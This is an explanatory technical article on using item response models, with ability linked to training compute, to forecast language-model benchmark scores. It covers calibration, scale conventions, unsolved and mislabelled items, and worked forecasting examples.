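# Item response models with ability tied to training compute for forecasting benchmark scores

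## What are item response models and scaling laws?

An item response model is a formula for the chance that a particular test taker answers a particular question correctly. Psychologists developed the main versions in the 1950s and 1960s for tests taken by people. Scaling laws, which are much newer, relate the performance of a language model (a program that produces text by predicting what comes next) to the amount of computation used to train it. The two can be used together to forecast the test score of a model that nobody has trained.

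Developers want such forecasts to help decide whether a large model is worth paying for, since they can train a whole set of small models for a fraction of its price. In a typical case, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024, *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*) trained 16 models with between 190 million and 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and used them to predict the scores of two models with 7 billion and 13 billion. Training all 16 took less than 1% of the computation used for the two large models.

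A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, called items, with known answers. A model's accuracy is the share of items it gets right. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) uses BIG-Bench Hard as test material, which has 6,511 items in 23 groups, covering topics including Boolean logic and sarcasm. Many benchmarks are multiple choice, so a model that guesses at random among four options scores about 25%.

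### Training compute and the scaling law for loss

Training compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that go into training a model. A short formula estimates it well:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or word pieces, in the training text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explain the 6 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4N more, so the total is 6N per token. The smaller of the two large models in the case above has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 3.95 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3.95 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

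Training directly reduces the loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. At each position in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over a large amount of text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls as a power law in parameters, data and compute, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Their exponent for well-allocated compute was about 0.05, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89.

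The form most people use now comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who fitted it to more than 400 training runs:

L = E + A/N^p + B/D^q

E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third is the penalty for having seen only D tokens. When the loss minus E is plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, the points lie close to a straight line, which is easy to extrapolate. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local empirical model rather than a theorem, because different training regimes have different slopes.

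Models trained with the same compute can also differ in accuracy. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an older model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher. For this reason researchers sort models into families. A model family is a set of models of different sizes that share nearly the same recipe and training data, such as the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Compute indicates fairly well which of two models in the same family is better, but it is less reliable when the models come from different families.

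### Why accuracy is harder to extrapolate than loss

Accuracy has a floor at the guessing rate and a ceiling at 100%, but a straight line can extend past both. Suppose three models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, score 26%, 28% and 40% on a four-option benchmark. A line through the first two scores predicts only 30% for the third model. A line through the second and third predicts a score above 100% after compute grows by another factor of a million. Small models that score near the floor are the cheapest to train, but they provide the least information about where accuracy will begin to rise.

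Right-or-wrong scoring also makes benchmark scores harder to forecast. On a multiple-choice item, the evaluator usually takes the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. If the probability of the correct option climbs from 0.10 to 0.30 while a wrong option stays at 0.35, the recorded answer remains wrong, but a little more training can make it right. Accuracy can therefore jump between one model size and the next, while the average probability of the correct option rises more predictably. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) takes this contrast from earlier work and builds on it. Some studies therefore record the probability of the correct option for each item instead of marking the answer right or wrong.

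One common remedy is to forecast in two steps, first predicting the loss on the correct answers from model size and data, then predicting accuracy from that loss with an S-shaped curve. Bhagia and colleagues got an average error of about 4 percentage points over eight benchmarks this way, compared with over 30 points when they predicted accuracy directly from model size and data. I would not conclude from this that one-step forecasts generally do poorly, though.

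*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) forecasts benchmark results directly from training FLOP. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a two-parameter law that fits accuracy to compute once a model scores above chance.

### The item response formula

Most of these methods lean on the same S-shaped curve, the logistic function:

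σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function turns any number x into a value between 0 and 1. At x = 0 it gives 0.5, at x = 2 about 0.88 and at x = −2 about 0.12. Each one-unit increase in x multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7, which changes the probability a lot when x is near 0 but hardly at all when x is far from 0.

The one-parameter item response model applies this curve to the gap between a test taker and a question. Every test taker has an ability θ, every item has a difficulty b, and the chance of a correct answer is σ(θ − b). When ability equals difficulty the chance is even. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a, which sets how steeply the chance rises near the item's difficulty, and gives σ(a(θ − b)). The three-parameter model adds a guessing floor g, the chance that a test taker of very low ability answers correctly anyway:

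P = g + (1 − g) σ(a(θ − b))

Setting g = 0 gives back the two-parameter model, and fixing a = 1 as well gives back the one-parameter model. For an item of difficulty b = 0 the chances of a correct answer are:

| Ability θ | One parameter (a = 1, g = 0) | Two parameters (a = 2, g = 0) | Three parameters (a = 2, g = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
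| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

With a guessing floor, the chance at θ = b is no longer one half but halfway between g and 1, here 0.625.

The floor matters more for multiple-choice questions than for open-ended ones. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted all three models to the answers of about 100 language models and used each fit to select the most informative half of the items. On open-ended mathematics problems, the two- and three-parameter models chose nearly the same items, with a typical overlap of 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. On multiple-choice questions, the overlap was 0.59. The likely explanation is that language models can rarely guess the answer to an open-ended problem.

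The formula assumes local independence, meaning that once θ is known, a test taker's success on one item carries no further information about success on another. The ability scale also has no natural zero or unit. For example, adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions the same. *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual fix, which is to give abilities a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An ability of 1.3 therefore has meaning only in relation to the items and the other test takers.

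### Origins in educational testing

Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, describe two separate lines in the history of item response models. In the United States, Louis Thurstone plotted the share of correct answers against school grade in 1925 and got S-shaped curves whose steepness varied from question to question. Ledyard Tucker gave the curve a formula in 1946, using the cumulative normal distribution, and Frederic Lord published one- and two-parameter models based on it in 1952. Allan Birnbaum then replaced the normal curve with the logistic curve, which has almost the same shape and is easier to work with, and set out the one-, two- and three-parameter versions in 1968.

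Georg Rasch arrived at the one-parameter model differently, starting from data on a Danish military examination in 1952. His 1960 book gives the probability of a correct answer as ξ/(ξ + δ), where ξ is proficiency and δ is difficulty. Substituting ξ = e^θ and δ = e^b gives σ(θ − b).

Followers of Rasch and Lord argued for decades about what to do when data did not fit the model. Rasch's followers held that the data were bad, while Lord's held that the model should fit the data. Testing organisations mostly adopted one-parameter models because these models work with modest numbers of test takers. The same reason applies to testing language models, since there are far fewer of them than there are students.

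### Joining ability to compute

An examiner of people can learn a candidate's ability only from the answers. Language models differ in that their developers know a good deal about them beforehand, including a quantity that strongly affects how well they do. The whole subject rests on using that quantity to fill in θ. For model i and item j:

P_ij = g_j + (1 − g_j) σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j))

θ_i = α + β log C_i

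The first equation is the item model and the second is the compute link. The item parameters come from existing models' answers, and the link gives the planned model's ability. The average of P over all items is the planned model's forecast accuracy. With base-10 logarithms, β is the gain in ability from ten times the compute. Both α and β may differ between model families to account for better training recipes.

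If β = 1, a hundredfold increase in compute adds 2 to ability. For a model that starts at θ = −1, this raises the chance of answering the three-parameter item in the table correctly from 34% to 91%. On an otherwise identical item of difficulty 5, the same gain in ability leaves the chance at about 25%.

Truong and colleagues found that fitted abilities lie roughly on a line against log C, the logarithm of training compute. Their data cover many checkpoints (saved stages of a training run), but no model above 1 billion parameters. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives a reason for ability to follow log C, based on how loss scales. If the part of the loss above its floor is a power law in compute, then its logarithm is linear in log C, and benchmark scores look S-shaped against either logarithm. However, this argument produces the asymmetric Gompertz curve rather than the symmetric logistic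 curve, so the logistic form is a convenient approximation that scaling laws do not strictly imply.

The item response model also assumes invariance, meaning that an item's difficulty, discrimination and guessing floor are the same for the future model as for the models used to estimate them.

### Single questions or whole benchmarks

Many forecasts treat a whole benchmark as one item instead of modeling each question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this with the two-parameter formula, score = σ(a(θ − b)), where each benchmark has a single difficulty b and a single slope a. The slope then reflects how widely the questions vary in difficulty, so a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions has a shallow slope even if each question has a steep one.

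As Kearns explains, the step is justified if all the questions in a benchmark are equally difficult, because the expected share of correct answers then equals the chance of success on any one question, and the item formula applies unchanged. Questions in real benchmarks vary in difficulty, and the resulting error can be large. In a hypothetical benchmark where half the items have difficulty −2 and half have difficulty 2, all with a = 2 and no guessing, models with abilities −2 and −1 would score 25% and 44%. A single logistic curve through those two points predicts 82% for a model of ability 1. The true expected score is 56%, because that model would answer nearly all the easy items correctly but few of the hard ones. An item-level model with the correct difficulties would predict this score.

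Modeling individual questions requires data on how each AI system answered them. Developers routinely publish benchmark scores but publish the underlying answers much less often. For their item-level study, Truong and colleagues needed a table with a row for each of 6,612 checkpoints and a column for each of 37,682 questions, or about 249 million entries.

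## How are item difficulty and discrimination estimated from existing models?

Researchers estimate an item's difficulty and discrimination from existing models' answers to it, a step known as calibration. The data form a table with one row per model and one column per item, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Many cells are usually empty because few models have been run on every benchmark. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, built a table of 172 models and 217,268 questions from 22 datasets and left the empty cells out of the calculation.

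### Fitting the curves

Any set of abilities, difficulties and discriminations gives each cell a probability P_ij that model i answers item j correctly. The log-likelihood measures how well these probabilities match the recorded answers Y_ij:

log L = Σ [Y_ij log P_ij + (1 − Y_ij) log(1 − P_ij)]

The sum runs over the filled cells, and maximum-likelihood estimation picks the parameters that maximize it. For example, suppose four models have known abilities of −1, 0, 1 and 2, and only the two stronger ones solve an item. If discrimination is held at 1, the estimated difficulty is the value at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number, two. This value is b = 0.5, halfway between the abilities of the second and third models.

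In practice nobody knows the abilities beforehand, so joint estimation estimates them along with the item parameters. The program holds the item parameters fixed and finds the best abilities, then holds the abilities fixed and finds the best item parameters, and repeats this until the estimates stop changing. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) use this method in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* and warn that it can stop at a solution that is not the best one. Errors in the abilities also cause errors in the item parameters. This is a serious problem for a school test with forty questions, but a smaller one when each language model has answered thousands.

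Marginal estimation fits the items without first fixing each model's ability. It assumes that abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and averages the likelihood of each model's answers over that distribution. The usual algorithm alternates between computing how probable each ability is for each model and re-estimating the items with those probabilities as weights. After the items are fitted, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) estimates each model's ability as the most probable value given its answers and the fitted items. The normal distribution is assumed for convenience, since published language models are not a random sample from any population.

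### Why the scale needs a convention

Because the ability scale has no natural zero or unit, anyone can shift and stretch it. Pick any number m and any positive number s, and make these replacements throughout:

θ → (θ − m)/s  b → (b − m)/s  a → s × a

Dividing every ability θ and difficulty b by a positive number s, and multiplying every discrimination a by s, leaves a(θ − b) and every predicted probability unchanged. For example, a model of ability 1 has an 88% chance of correctly answering an item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 2. If s = 2, the ability becomes 0.5 and the discrimination 4, and the chance is still 88%. Flipping the sign of all three parameters also leaves the predictions unchanged, so the fitting program needs a rule that higher ability means better performance, in addition to one that fixes the scale.

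Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, impose the usual mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1 on the abilities by adding a penalty to the fit that grows as the abilities' mean and standard deviation depart from those values. Takayama and Shimizu also describe fixing the average item parameters instead.

The convention also affects the link to compute. Dividing all abilities by s changes the slope of θ = α + β log C from β to β/s, so two studies can report β = 1 and β = 0.5 for identical progress. Their slopes are comparable only if the two calibrations share items or models that link the scales. Similarly, adding strong new models and resetting the mean ability to 0 lowers the ability estimate of every older model, even though their answers haven't changed.

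### Items that no model has solved

Suppose all four models in the example above fail an item. The likelihood is the product of their chances of failing, and it keeps rising towards 1 as the difficulty grows. A difficulty of 10 fits better than 5, and 100 fits better than 10, so the item has no finite maximum-likelihood difficulty.

A program can still estimate the difficulty if it has a prior, which is a distribution describing which difficulties are plausible before anyone looks at the answers. The estimate is the difficulty that maximises the likelihood times the prior. The table below shows the result for the four models, with discrimination fixed at 1 and a bell-shaped prior centred on 0.

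| Standard deviation of the prior | Estimated difficulty | Predicted chance for the best existing model (θ = 2) | Predicted chance for a future model (θ = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 65% | 93% |
| 3 | 3.3 | 22% | 67% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3% | 21% |

The answers are the same in every row, yet the forecast for the future model ranges from 21% to 93%. Four failures are some evidence that the item isn't easy, but they put no upper limit on its difficulty. Testing more weak models would not help much, because we would expect them to fail whether the item is hard or very hard. This is a worse problem for forecasting than for ranking existing models, because a future model's gains must come largely from items that current models fail.

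Before fitting, many studies delete items that every model fails. The 2025 paper by Truong and colleagues removes questions with identical responses, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues remove items on which the models do not vary. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 of 20,986 items because every generative model gave the same answer, though every model was right on most of these. Deletion is harmless for comparing existing models, because an item that all of them fail cannot separate them. But a forecast of the full benchmark score must include these items. If a fifth of a benchmark is unsolved and a future model is predicted to score 90% on the fitted items, its score on the whole benchmark could be from 72% to 92%, depending on how many of the unsolved items it solves.

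The same problem is harder to see in multiple-choice items because models can guess correctly. If 30 models guess independently among four options, the chance that all of them miss is about 1 in 5,600, so a very hard item will usually have some correct answers. Its success rate will be near 25%, and any difficulty well above the best model's ability will fit the data about equally well.

The discrimination estimate can also grow without limit. In the first example, the two weaker models failed the item and the two stronger ones solved it. If discrimination is free to vary, a steeper curve always fits that pattern better, so the best fit is a vertical step. Such splits often occur by chance when the sample of models is small.

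Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how well estimates of discrimination carry over to other models, with and without priors. They randomly split their models into two halves, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and measured the same items' discrimination in the other. Without priors, the items kept 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests. With priors on the slopes and intercepts of the curves, they kept 68% and 76%. A steep slope estimated from a few dozen models without a prior is therefore probably exaggerated, and would make a forecast jump too suddenly.

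### Item and test information

The precision of an ability estimate depends on which items the model answered. In the two-parameter model, the information that an item carries at ability θ is

I(θ) = a² P(θ) (1 − P(θ))

An item gives the most information about a model's ability when the model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and this information grows with the square of the item's discrimination. Test information is the sum over all items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is about one divided by the square root of that sum. A hundred items with difficulty 0 and discrimination 2 give a standard error of 0.10 for a model of ability 0, but 0.38 for a model of ability 2, which answers nearly all of them correctly.

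Guessing reduces the information most at the bottom of the ability scale. For a model whose ability is two units below the difficulty of an item with discrimination 2, a guessing floor of 0.25 cuts the information to about a twentieth, because most of the model's correct answers are lucky guesses. This is the main reason small models are of little use for calibrating hard multiple-choice items.

The same formula, summed over models instead of items, gives the precision of an item's difficulty estimate when its discrimination is known. With thirty models of ability 0 and a discrimination of 1, the standard error is about 0.4 for an item of difficulty 0 and about 1.4 for an item of difficulty 4. Difficulty estimates therefore become less precise well before items are so hard that no model has solved them.

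Evaluators can also use item information to choose questions adaptively, always asking the one that is most informative at the current ability estimate. In simulations by Truong and colleagues (2025), this cut the number of questions needed for a reliable estimate by 53% on average.

Some benchmarks provide little information at any ability level. In the data for their 2026 scaling-law paper, Truong and colleagues found a low, flat information curve for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and a pronounced peak for ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. They attribute BoolQ's curve to the similarity of its items, whose difficulties have a standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.55 for ARC Challenge. This seems to be only part of the explanation, because under the formula, items of equal difficulty would produce a tall, narrow peak if their slopes were steep. A low curve over the range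 of the models' abilities therefore points to shallow slopes.

### How many parameters per item?

Each additional item parameter must be justified with data from a few hundred models at most. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, using the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. The benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones that look harmful, and tell the truth. They fitted the one-, two- and three-parameter item response models, and a fourth that adds a slip parameter, which caps the probability of a correct answer below 100% because strong models sometimes make careless errors.

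Likelihood-ratio tests rejected equal discriminations on all eight benchmarks, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Fitted discriminations within a benchmark differed by roughly a factor of ten. Adding a guessing floor improved AIC, a score that balances fit against the number of parameters, on only one benchmark, HarmBench, and adding a slip parameter improved it on none. On several benchmarks the four-parameter model fitted worse than the three-parameter model it contains, so the program must have failed to find the optimum.

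BIC, a similar score that penalises each parameter more heavily, favoured equal discriminations on seven of the eight. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute this to the size of the penalty. That explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because discriminations can truly differ and still be too noisy to estimate separately from about 170 models. The 2025 results of Truong and colleagues fit this reading. On their 22 datasets, mostly capability tests, neither the two- nor the three-parameter model predicted held-out answers better than the one-parameter model, and they suspect that they had too few test takers.

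The finding about guessing probably does not carry over to multiple-choice capability tests. The models in the safety study wrote free responses that a judge marked, so they had no one-in-four chance of guessing correctly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest that the exception, HarmBench, may reflect a lenient judge, which would have the same effect as a guessing floor.

The multiple-choice data in the 2025 study by Truong and colleagues do not settle whether a guessing floor is needed either, because the study scored its fitted models by AUC. This is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, and it ranges from 0.5 for random ranking to 1. Applying the same guessing floor to every probability leaves their order unchanged, so the AUC stays the same. But the floor would raise a weak model's predicted accuracy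 from near 0% to near 25%.

A reasonable compromise is to fix the floor at one divided by the number of options, as Land and Bikel do when they first estimate abilities. This is an approximation, because models choose some wrong options so often that they score below chance on those items. When Land and Bikel also fixed the floor at chance for individual items, their detection of faulty questions got worse.

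### Using probabilities in place of right or wrong

A single right-or-wrong answer carries little information, but evaluators can often see the probability that a model gave to the correct option. Truong and colleagues built Beta-IRT to use this probability. It keeps the same curve for the expected response, p = σ(a(θ − b)), and treats the observed probability as a draw from a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1, with mean p and precision φ. The variance is p(1 − p)/(1 + φ), compared with p(1 − p) for one right-or-wrong answer, so each observed probability counts for more when precision is higher.

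Truong and colleagues tested Beta-IRT on simulated data with 100 items and between 2 and 128 test takers, running 10 trials of each size. In the one-parameter case, Beta-IRT recovered the true difficulties with a typical error below 0.05 from only two test takers. They report that the right-or-wrong version needed at least 64 test takers for comparable accuracy. This overstates the right-or-wrong version's accuracy, since the information formula gives an error of around 0.3 with 64 test takers. When discriminations also had to be estimated, Beta-IRT's error stayed below 0.7 at every size, and the right-or-wrong version came close only with 128 test takers. An error near 0.7 would be large, given that the true difficulties had a standard deviation of 1.

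The simulation's set-up strongly favours Beta-IRT. Each simulated probability was the true one plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Near p = 0.5, estimating a probability that precisely from right-or-wrong answers would take 2,500 independent attempts at the question, so two such test takers provide as much information as thousands of right-or-wrong answers. Apart from this noise, the simulated data followed the item response curve exactly, whereas a real model may answer a question about an obscure fact correctly and miss an easier one. Those deviations are likely to be far larger than 0.01 and do not shrink when the probabilities are recorded more precisely. The simulation shows that using probabilities can reduce the number of test takers needed, but not that two real models are enough. Truong and colleagues then used the method in real forecasts, with results that varied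 by benchmark.

Probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models, and models that reason at length before answering have no simple probability to record. Takayama and Shimizu's framework can fit probabilities and right-or-wrong scores together. It keeps the log-likelihood formula given earlier but lets Y_ij be any number from 0 to 1, so a probability of 0.7 counts as seven tenths of a correct answer. This gives sensible estimates as long as both kinds of response have the same average for a given ability.

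In their simulations, adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models with right-or-wrong answers improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 models with right-or-wrong answers. Adding models with right-or-wrong answers to 100 models with probabilities made the estimates worse at first, because the fit gave the noisier data equal weight. Takayama and Shimizu acknowledge that the low noise of the simulated probabilities was again an assumption.

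They then applied the framework to MMLU, using 6,544 model entries from two public leaderboards, 22 of which appeared on both. For those 22, the right-or-wrong records tended to give higher abilities than the probabilities did. Most of the gap in average scores disappeared when they treated the most probable option as the model's answer and marked it right or wrong. A model that assigns a probability of 0.4 to the correct option and 0.2 to each of the others scores 1 for accuracy but 0.4 for probability. Item parameters fitted to probabilities therefore predict the average probability of the correct option, and a forecaster who wants accuracy needs to convert that prediction.

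### Faulty items

Some questions have the wrong answer marked as correct. In one that Land and Bikel found, two people each eat 4 apples a day for 30 days, and the answer key gives the total as 150. The true total, 240, is not among the options. When the true answer is an option, strong models choose it and are marked wrong, while weak models sometimes choose the wrong answer and are marked right. The question then has a negative discrimination, meaning that the success rate falls as ability rises.

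Programs often allow only positive discriminations, so when the success rate on an item falls as ability rises, they assign the item either a nearly flat slope or a very high difficulty. A very high difficulty can mislead a forecast, because the item looks like a hard question that better models will eventually solve, when better models are less likely to be marked correct on it.

Land and Bikel looked for such items in seven benchmarks, using the answers of 114 models. For each item they fitted one curve that rises to 100% for very strong models and another that ends at 0%. The second curve fit better for 874 items, about 5% of those fitted. GPT-5.4 weighed other models' arguments for each answer and judged 95% of the 200 clearest cases to be mislabelled. Ranking the items by low discrimination in an ordinary two-parameter fit gave a rate of only 72.5%. GPT-5.4 is itself a strong model,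 so it may share some of the errors of the models it was assessing.

Unsolved items deserve particular suspicion. Land and Bikel manually inspected the 27 items that every generative model got wrong. Their verdicts add up to 22 mislabelled items and 5 with no clear best answer, so none was simply hard. But most of the 27 asked which of two responses was better, and the results could be very different for unsolved mathematics problems.

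Models' answers alone are not always enough to tell a mislabelled question from a misleading one. The method also flagged six questions that Land and Bikel treated as correctly labelled, from GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-checked graduate-level science questions. Weaker models seemed to guess on these, while stronger ones agreed on a plausible wrong option. The chance of a correct answer therefore falls as ability rises, just as it does for a mislabelled question. But a future model might get the question right, so a forecaster has to read it to know whether to delete it.

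An item with no errors can also be uninformative. In Takayama and Shimizu's fit, 121 of the 270 high-school mathematics questions had a discrimination of zero, compared with 5 of the 193 in high-school government and politics. Difficulty means little for an item with zero discrimination, because its curve is flat and the chance of success never crosses one half.

### Models that are not independent

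The likelihood multiplies probabilities across models, which treats their responses as independent. But many language models share training data or derive from the same base model, and they tend to make the same mistakes. The independence assumption therefore makes the item parameters look more certain than they are and biases difficulty estimates towards the values for the most common model family.

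Even a small amount of shared error greatly reduces the effective number of models. If the results of 100 equally able models on an item have a correlation of just 0.05 after accounting for ability, they provide about as much information about its difficulty as 17 independent models. Land and Bikel selected their 114 models so that no two had answer patterns correlated at 0.8 or more, but they caution that the effective number is still below 114. The 6,612 checkpoints in Truong and colleagues' scaling study come from only 350 combinations of training data and model size. Takayama and Shimizu add that asking one model the same question repeatedly reduces noise but does not add test takers.

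### Predicting difficulty from the question itself

Ordinary calibration estimates a question's difficulty from models' answers, so it doesn't work well for new questions, which no model has answered, or for unsolved ones, which no model has answered correctly. Truong and colleagues (2025) estimated difficulty from the question's wording instead. They used the language model Llama-3-8B to convert each question into a list of 4,096 numbers, then fitted a linear formula that predicts difficulty from those numbers. Across the 22 datasets, the predicted difficulties explained models' answers about as well as ordinary calibration did, including on questions held out of the fitting.

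Software tasks are harder to judge from their description. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) predicted the difficulty of tasks for coding agents, which are language models with tools for working on a whole codebase. Their predictions used each task's problem statement, reference solution, tests and code state. On new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, this reached an AUC of 0.841, while the best score from the problem statement alone was 0.786. Using each agent's average success rate for every task gave 0.718, and difficulties calibrated from the agents' actual results gave 0.945.

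For a benchmark that no agent had tried, the predictions were much weaker. Ge and colleagues got an AUC of 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO, a set of tasks about making programs faster, against about 0.91 with calibrated difficulties. They call these predictions a coarse first estimate. Even that description may be optimistic for forecasting scores, because AUC doesn't measure errors that affect all the tasks equally. If every predicted difficulty were 1 too low, the forecast for a model with a true 50% chance on each task would be 73%.

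Predicting difficulty from an item's text can still improve on a prior that treats all unsolved items alike, because it gives each item its own initial estimate. But the formula can only be fitted to items with known difficulties, which are the ones existing models sometimes solve. For a question far too hard for any existing model, the formula extrapolates in the same direction as the forecast it is meant to support.

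## How does training compute turn into a predicted score for an unbuilt model?

Once researchers have calibrated a benchmark's items, they can predict a planned model's score from its training compute. They put the compute link θ = α + β log C into the item curve and average over the N items:

S(C) = (1/N) Σ [g_j + (1 − g_j) σ(a_j(α + β log C − b_j))]

S(C) is the expected accuracy of a model trained with compute C. The coefficients α and β come from smaller models, ideally of the same family as the planned one. Logarithms are again to base 10.

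Truong and colleagues use this equation, without the guessing floor, to forecast scores in their 2026 scaling study. The usual method predicts loss first and then the score, which in their formulation requires fitting seven parameters for each benchmark and training recipe. Once the items are calibrated, a new recipe requires fitting only α and β.

### The shape of the predicted curve

Without guessing, a model reaches even odds on item j when α + β log C equals b_j. Solving for compute gives

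log C_j = (b_j − α)/β

Offsetting one extra unit of difficulty therefore takes 10^(1/β) times as much compute, which is ten times as much if β = 1 and a hundred times as much if β = 0.5.

The derivative of σ(x) is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)). Writing p_j for the chance of success on item j, the slope of the benchmark curve without guessing is

dS/d(log C) = (β/N) Σ a_j p_j (1 − p_j)

An item adds most to the slope of the predicted score when the model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If p is the chance of a correct answer, the item's contribution is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and below 0.05 at 95%. The benchmark score therefore rises fastest over the range of compute where many items pass the 50% mark, and it barely rises where there is a gap in item difficulty. If the model can also guess the answer with probability g, the item's contribution is multiplied by 1 − g.

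Far above an item's difficulty, the chance of an error is close to e^(−a(θ − b)). Substituting the compute link turns this into a power law:

1 − p ≈ e^(a(b − α)) × C^(−aβ/2.303)

The 2.303 is the natural logarithm of 10. If a and β are both 1, ten times the compute divides the error rate by about 2.7. When a model's ability is far below an item's difficulty, its success rate grows by the same power law, so a 1% success rate would rise to about 2.7%. The average error on a whole benchmark falls more slowly than this until the model's ability has passed the difficulty of the hardest items.

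### A worked example

In this example, a benchmark has five items with difficulties −1, 0, 1, 2 and 4, all with discrimination 1 and no guessing, and a model family has ability θ = log C − 22, where C is training compute in FLOP. A developer has trained three models in the family, with 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, and wants to predict the score of a fourth trained with 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Compute (FLOP) | θ | b = −1 | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 4 | Accuracy |
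|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | −1 | 50% | 27% | 12% | 5% | 1% | 19% |
| 10²² | 0 | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% | 2% | 33% |
| 10²³ | 1 | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 5% | 49% |
| 10²⁴ (forecast) | 2 | 95% | 88% | 73% | 50% | 12% | 64% |

The five items reach even odds of a correct answer at 10²¹, 10²², 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP. The forecast score for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is the average of its probabilities of answering each item correctly, (0.953 + 0.881 + 0.731 + 0.500 + 0.119)/5 = 0.637, or 64%. By the slope formula, the score is rising by about 16 points per tenfold increase in compute at 10²³ FLOP and by 14 points at 10²⁴.

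A straight line through the last two accuracies would also have predicted 64%, so the item model adds nothing here when compute increases by only a factor of ten. But at 10²⁶ FLOP the straight line predicts 96% and the item model 86%, and at 10²⁷ the straight line predicts more than 100%.

Suppose the last tenfold increase in compute adds 0.8 to ability instead of 1. The new model's ability is then 1.8, and the forecast drops to 61%.

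If the hardest item instead has difficulty 3, a model with an ability of 2 has a 27% chance of solving it, up from 12%, and the forecast becomes 67%. This difference would be hard to detect in the existing models' total scores, because it changes the accuracy of the 10²³ model by only 1.4 points. On a benchmark of 1,000 items in the same mix, that model's score has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points from chance alone. The models' answers to individual items are much more informative. The 10²³ model would solve about 24 of the 200 hardest items if their difficulty is 3, but only 9 or 10 if it is 4. But the developer needs some way other than these answers to know which items are in that group.

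Chance also limits how closely a real score can match a perfect forecast. If the answers are independent once ability is known, the 10²⁴ model's score has a standard deviation of 1.2 points on 1,000 such items and 17 points on five.

### Fitting the line after the item model or inside it

In the most common procedure, researchers first estimate each existing model's ability from its answers, then fit an ordinary regression line to ability against log C. Truong and colleagues estimate α and β this way. They fit the line using only the final checkpoint of each model size, because the learning-rate schedule makes it hard to assign an accurate compute figure to a half-trained model.

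The alternative is to make the line part of the item model and fit everything at once:

θ_i = α + β log C_i + ε_i

Here ε_i is the part of model i's ability that compute doesn't explain. It follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and a variance that the program estimates along with α, β and the item parameters. Psychometricians call this latent regression because the outcome is ability, which nobody observes directly.

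In *Descriptive and explanatory item response models*, Wilson and De Boeck set out the latent regression version of the one-parameter model. They call an item response model descriptive if it only assigns each person an ability, and explanatory if it also derives abilities from known properties of the people. They trace the latent regression version to work by Verhelst and Eggen in 1989 and Zwinderman in 1991, and cite a similar two-parameter model by Mislevy from 1987.

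Their example uses 316 people's answers to 24 questions about verbal aggression, with gender and a general anger score as the known properties. Each extra point on the anger score added 0.057 to the latent tendency (standard error 0.016), but anger explained only about 4% of the variance between people. A predictor that weak would be useless for forecasting an individual's answers. The method is promising for language models only because compute explains much more of the variance between models.

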